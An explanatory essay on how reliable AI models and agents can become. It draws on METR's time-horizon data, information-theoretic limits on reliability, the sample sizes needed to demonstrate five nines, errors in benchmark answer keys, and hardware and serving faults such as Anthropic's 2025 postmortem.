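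Most models handled faults and changes of format well, but many failed when the same instruction was reworded. Consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computation varied widely.

Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller models were often as consistent or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning models, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. The comparison may understate the benefit of reasoning, because the researchers turned off random sampling wherever they could but had to leave reasoning models on their default settings.

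### What the score leaves out

A model's error rate can fall while its reliability score stays flat. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, so a model that improves from 60 to 90 percent under both keeps the same robustness score. The formula for consistent outcomes gives 0.64 to a task that an agent completes either 10 or 90 percent of the time, and zero to one it completes half the time. A model's score therefore drops when it goes from always failing a task to sometimes completing it, which may partly explain why small models look so consistent. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that are independent of accuracy, which is a reasonable aim, but if reliability is defined more simply as the share of right answers, the newer models did become more reliable.

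Slow progress is also roughly what we would expect from the scaling studies. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 25-fold in two years. With the exponents of 0.13 to 0.37 that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, that would cut errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3, far short of the tenfold cut needed to add one nine of reliability.

The study has other limits. It used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. The equal weighting of the three parts was the researchers' choice. On τ-bench they kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, and even a model that succeeded at all of them could have an error rate of about 2 percent.

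The faulty tasks had distorted predictability scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that is confidently right but marked wrong looks overconfident. When the team removed these tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, but consistency did not reliably improve.

Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. They accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are nowhere near it. Until agents reach it, two with the same accuracy can differ as Models A and B did, and an operator can guard more easily against failures on a fixed set of tasks.

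The reply works well for agents that fail a tenth of their tasks or more, but it becomes weaker as accuracy rises. At an average success rate of 98 percent, the consistency of outcomes can't be lower than 0.92, and at 99.999 percent it can't be lower than 0.99996. By that point, measuring consistency adds almost nothing to measuring accuracy. Measuring robustness is still useful, because an agent could be 99.999 percent reliable on a benchmark's wording and much less reliable on a customer's. The objection also doesn't settle whether compute or something else would make a model that accurate.

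### Longer tasks at 50 and 80 percent success

METR's measurements give more support to the idea that reliability rises with capability. METR uses about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a measured or estimated human completion time. A model attempts every task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the human completion time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is defined the same way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

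| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% divided by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

The figures are METR's, with those for o3 and GPT-5 relayed by the forum contributor tdko. The first four rows come from an older set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger set, which raised GPT-5's 50 percent horizon by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent.

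Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, the 80 percent horizon grew about 12-fold and the 50 percent horizon at least 16-fold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study, found almost identical doubling times for the two horizons, 213 and 212 days. It attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. On METR's tasks, then, more capable models fail less often at a given task length, although an 80 percent success rate is still below one nine (90 percent).

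Individual models depart from this pattern. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon doubled while the 80 percent horizon rose by two minutes. That difference could be mostly noise, since METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon ran from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complains that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. Mythos Preview's horizon is hard to measure because of the tasks used. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

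METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use the company's models. On real research tasks, the 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered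 none of the tests useful. Gains in reliability on tasks that a program can score may therefore be weak evidence of reliability in the rest of a researcher's job.

### A constant chance of failure

It is tempting to extend these horizons from 80 percent to 99.999 percent, and the simplest way to do it is the constant failure rate that Ord proposed. Under that model, an agent's 50 percent horizon h is its half-life, and the longest task it completes with probability p has length

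h × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

In Ord's model, an agent's horizon at 80 percent success is 0.32 times its horizon at 50 percent. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would therefore have a horizon of about 5 hours at 80 percent, 28 minutes at 98 percent and 0.8 seconds at 99.999 percent. Ord offered the model as a rough baseline for METR's tasks and left open whether it would hold for others.

The measured horizons don't fit a constant failure rate. Every ratio in the table is below 0.32, and the ratios for the two Opus models are less than a third of that. Given how well the agents do on long tasks, they fail more often on short ones than a constant rate implies.

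Repeated runs of the same task don't fit a constant failure rate either. METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50 percent horizon of 2 h 17 min, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same constant failure rate, six runs of a task in that range would all have the same outcome at most 7 percent of the time. Many of these failures are therefore systematic in the sense used earlier, and a 50 percent horizon depends much more on which tasks a model can do at all than on how often it fails at tasks it can do.

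Part of the mismatch comes from how METR calculates the horizons. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that the fitted S-curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent one rose from 0.10 to roughly a quarter.

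Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Timings vary widely between people, and METR estimates that 80 percent of them fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Its tentative correction for these errors gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 h 38 min and 1 h 16 min, a ratio of 0.17. Neither adjustment raises the ratio to 0.32.

### Curves that agree only in the middle

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the failure rate change during a task. A shape parameter κ of 1 means the rate is constant, and a lower κ means it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a κ below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at about 0.37. Each doubling of the time spent on a task lowers the failure rate by about a quarter when κ is 0.6 and by about 35 percent when it is 0.37.

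More capable models had much lower failure rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton takes this as a hint that scaling makes errors rarer without making models better at avoiding failure as a task goes on, but warns against reading too much into such limited data. The evidence is weaker still because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same falling curve, as Zhao showed.

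The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. The next table is for an agent with horizons of 16 hours at 50 percent and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent, close to METR's figures for Mythos Preview. METR's curve and the Weibull curve pass through both points, while the constant-rate curve can match only the 50 percent horizon.

| Success required | Constant rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
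|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 98% | 28 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 99.999% | 0.8 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 0.006 seconds |

The longest and shortest answers differ by a factor of 5 at 98 percent and about 150 at 99.999 percent. The data can't show which is right. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted better for seven of 14 language models and the Weibull curve for the other seven. The two curves can be even further apart when they are fitted to all the results instead of two points. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord cites a case where their 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of 20, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at failure rates around 1 in 10,000 would take more than 10,000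 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has about 230.

METR also tried a curve that gives no horizon for 99.999 percent reliability, because it assumes that agents succeed at most 99.5 percent of the time even on the easiest tasks. METR loosely based that limit on research into how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. The curve predicted results it had not been fitted to about as well as METR's usual curve did. If it is right, agents cannot reach even 99.9 percent reliability on any task, however short.

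All these curves also assume that tasks get steadily easier for a model as they get shorter for a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. All three of the 98 percent horizons in the table fall within that range, so shortening a task there would barely improve an agent's chances. Horizons of a fraction of a second are stranger still, because METR's shortest tasks take a person about a second, and a person could read and answer hardly anything in less time.

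METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. It says measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would be much more sensitive to faulty tasks and choices of method. But it expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate as those at 50 and 80 percent, so the growth rate might be predictable even though the horizon itself is not.

If that is true, an agent's reliability on a task of fixed length would keep rising. Going from 98 to 99.999 percent on the same task would take about 11 doublings of the horizon at a constant failure rate, 13 on METR's curve and 16 on the Weibull curve. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's chart, that would take about 3.7 to 5.3 years. But this assumes there is no limit like the 99.5 percent one. If agents have even a small chance of failure that doesn't shrink as their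 horizons grow, longer horizons will never bring them to 99.999 percent.

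## Which tasks allow five nines, and how anyone would know

A model may also keep failing because the task doesn't include enough information to determine the right answer. If a customer asks what it costs to post a parcel but doesn't mention its weight, no amount of training compute, voting or practice will supply it.

### How much the input settles

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for every task. It is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits: a choice between two equally likely answers has one bit, and a choice among four has two. If H(Y) is the entropy of the right output Y before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is the number of bits that the input X removes, the ceiling is

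R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

Majumdar sorts tasks into three classes by this measure. In a "fully verifiable" task, the input determines the answer. For example, the only right answer to 35 × 43 is 1,505, so R* is 1. Writing a program to a complete specification also belongs in this class, because Majumdar treats the different programs that meet the specification as equivalent.

An "ideally verifiable" task has a definite answer, but the input omits information needed to determine it. Suppose postage depends on four equally common destinations and four equally common weight bands, with 16 different prices. The price has four bits of entropy. A customer who names only the destination supplies two of them, so R* is 0.5, and adding the weight raises it to 1. Majumdar also puts factual questions and medical diagnosis in this class, because looking something up or running more tests can supply missing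 information.

An "unverifiable" task has no single right answer. If a model must choose the better of two closing lines for a poem, and readers split 70 to 30, it can't agree with a randomly chosen reader more than 70 percent of the time. But whether a task is unverifiable depends on how someone defines it. The question of which line most readers prefer has a definite answer. Majumdar similarly advises firms to leave the subjective part of a job to a person and automate the rest.

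No model, whatever its size, can exceed the ceiling, because its output can't contain more information about the right answer than its input does. The model turns the input into an internal representation and produces its output from that, and each stage can lose information about the answer but can't create any. Extra context can raise the ceiling, but only as far as the facts it adds reduce uncertainty about the answer.

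The theorem limits how much information a model's answers convey, not how accurate they are. In the postage example, R* is 0.5, but four prices are still possible, so the best achievable accuracy is 25 percent. If 98 percent of the answers to some question are "yes" and the input gives no clue, R* is zero, but a model that always says "yes" is right 98 percent of the time. A model that swaps "yes" and "no" on every question conveys all the information but is never right.

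Majumdar derives a separate lower bound on the failure rate, but it gives no useful limit for tasks whose answers are almost fully determined, the only tasks on which a model could reach five nines. A simpler calculation shows how missing information limits reliability. If 1 request in 1,000 omits a detail that decides between two equally likely answers, even a perfect model will get 1 in 2,000 requests wrong on average, which is 50 times the error rate that five nines allows. It can avoid those errors only by asking for the detail or declining to answer.

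The ceiling also explains why the floor under pretraining loss needn't limit accuracy on arithmetic. Majumdar equates that floor with the uncertainty that remains after a model has read its input, averaged over all the tasks in the training mixture, and arithmetic contributes none of that uncertainty.

### Errors that must exist somewhere

Other theorems show that every language model must make mistakes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them. One starts with numbered lists of all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion.

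Another theorem uses the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and input. A model that tries must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only a finite number, adding a table of corrections to the model would solve the problem.

Neither theorem limits how often a model errs in use. The list argument constructs its right answers to contradict the models, so those answers have nothing to do with contract law or arithmetic. The same reasoning shows that a calculator gets some function wrong, even if it multiplies correctly. A model could also fail on infinitely many questions that no user ever asks, such as all those longer than a million words. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that errors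 on infinitely many inputs can have an arbitrarily small total probability if the training data and algorithm are good enough. The reliability ceiling, by contrast, is a quantity for a particular task, although nobody can observe it directly.

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that false statements in the training text set a minimum error rate for a model. They report that 2 to 3 percent of the claims in common web collections are demonstrably false, which would cap reliability at about 98 percent and rule out five nines in practice. But if a collection states a fact correctly 97 times and wrongly three times, a model that gives the most common version will be right. Such a minimum is more plausible for facts that appear only once or twice.

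### How many answers a test needs

Even if a task allows five nines, showing that a model has reached them takes a very large test. A model that errs once in 100,000 answers has about a 5 percent chance (0.99999^300,000) of giving 300,000 right answers in a row. A tester who sees 300,000 answers without an error can therefore claim at least 99.999 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. If the model makes any errors, the test must be longer.

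| Errors seen | Answers needed to claim 99.999% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 1.7 million |

A model that only just meets the target has a 5 percent chance of passing the 300,000-answer test, which allows no mistakes. To have an even chance of passing, a model needs a true error rate of about 1 in 430,000.

Estimating the error rate takes more answers than showing that it is low enough. At five nines, 10 million answers would contain about 100 errors, give or take 10, so the estimate would typically be within 10 percent of the true rate. Getting within 10 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 38 million answers.

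A model can produce 300,000 answers fairly cheaply, but someone also has to check which are right. At one minute per answer, that would take a person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The questions must also be sampled independently from the intended use, because asking one question 300,000 times would measure reliability only on that question. Searching for failure-prone inputs, as Kim and colleagues did, can shorten the test if the tester can list the possible inputs.

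### Mistakes in the answer key

Most benchmarks contain so many faulty questions that they can't measure even three nines. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks on which leading models already scored well. They gave each question to several models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the answer or removed the question if it was faulty.

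In their sample of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. That is 9 percent of the sample, although they give the figure as 5 percent in their text. One faulty question describes ten cattle stalls and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls". The models averaged 10.1 errors on the original sample and 5.2 on the cleaned one, so about half of their apparent mistakes were due to faults in the benchmark. On SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, 77 percent were.

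The models, which were current in January 2025, still made real mistakes on the cleaned GSM8K questions, and the best missed one of 274. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students needed, correctly calculated 737 and then rounded up to 738. It made the same mistake on 20 percent of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Someone who assumed that a benchmark's last few errors all came from bad questions would have had no reason to look for this mistake.

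Vendrow and colleagues count a model as passing a benchmark if it makes no errors on the cleaned version. Many models passed the easiest set, which has 150 questions. By the arithmetic above, a perfect score on 150 questions supports a claim of only about 98 percent reliability.

A much larger test would be difficult to clean to the standard that five nines requires. If 1 in 1,000 answers in the key were wrong, a model at five nines would make about three real errors on 300,000 questions and be marked wrong on about 300 others that it got right. A person could review all 303 disagreements in a few days, but would miss any question where the model and the key made the same mistake. Reviewers also make mistakes. On 100 questions that another team had also checked, the two teams disagreed about one, because an expert on the other team had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Keys that a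 program computes, like those for addition, avoid most of these problems.

More expert review doesn't necessarily solve the problem for complicated tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and three experts vetted each one before the benchmark was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

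About a third of the audited tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions. One test required a function called get_annotation, so it rejected working programs that used any other name. Nearly a fifth of the tasks had tests for features outside the task, such as fixes for two additional bugs. Tests like these reject correct programs, which makes a model look less reliable than it is. Stroebl and colleagues found the opposite problem, tests that accepted wrong programs.

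Memorised answers have the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned an option it had learned from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. A near-perfect score on this benchmark would therefore be a reason to suspect memorisation.

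OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

### Faults in chips and servers

So far "better hardware" has meant more computing power. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, faults in the machines that run the model could also matter.

Rounding can change a model's output from run to run even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,010. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that the order often depends on how many requests a server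 is processing together, which varies with how busy the server is.

The effect can be large on hard tests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1. A model that gave every important token a probability near 1 should therefore lose little reliability to rounding. More precise arithmetic also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, and found that accuracy varied much less with 32-bit numbers than with a common 16-bit format.

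Hardware faults can also make chips produce wrong results without warning, which is called silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) shows that it can cause sudden jumps in the loss during pretraining and lasting changes to the model's parameters. Larger training runs use more chips, so these faults have more chances to occur.

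*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) measured the effect of single faults by flipping individual bits while an 8-billion-parameter medical model answered 43 exam questions that it normally got right. Flips in the lowest 24 bits of a 32-bit number had no effect. Flips in the highest eight bits changed the chosen answer in 5.8 percent of 86 trials and changed some of the text in 84.9 percent.

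At that rate, high-bit faults would have to affect about 1 answer in 5,800 to cause 1 wrong choice in 100,000. It is unclear whether they are that common. Nobody seems to have published a rate per answer, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes corruption patterns in data-centre chips as underexplored.

Failures in serving software are well documented. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs.

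| Sonnet 4 requests | Share misrouted | Compared with a 0.001% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 August | 0.8% | 800 times |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 16,000 times |
| Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 180 times |
| Google Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | under 0.4 times |

A misrouted request didn't necessarily get a wrong answer, and Anthropic doesn't report how many did. But with 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, one additional wrong answer for every 800 misrouted requests would have used up the whole error allowance for five nines. On Vertex AI, the fault would have stayed within the allowance even if every misrouted request had failed.

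A different fault could make a model's output wrong even when the model gave the right answer nearly all the probability. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. When Anthropic tried to fix the cause in August 2025, it exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. No amount of pretraining would have fixed these bugs. Anthropic switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32-bit numbers, which was slightly less efficient.

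Anthropic's usual tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints prompted the investigation. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. For a service at five nines, those tests would need about a million checked answers to reliably detect a doubling of errors from 1 to 2 in 100,000.
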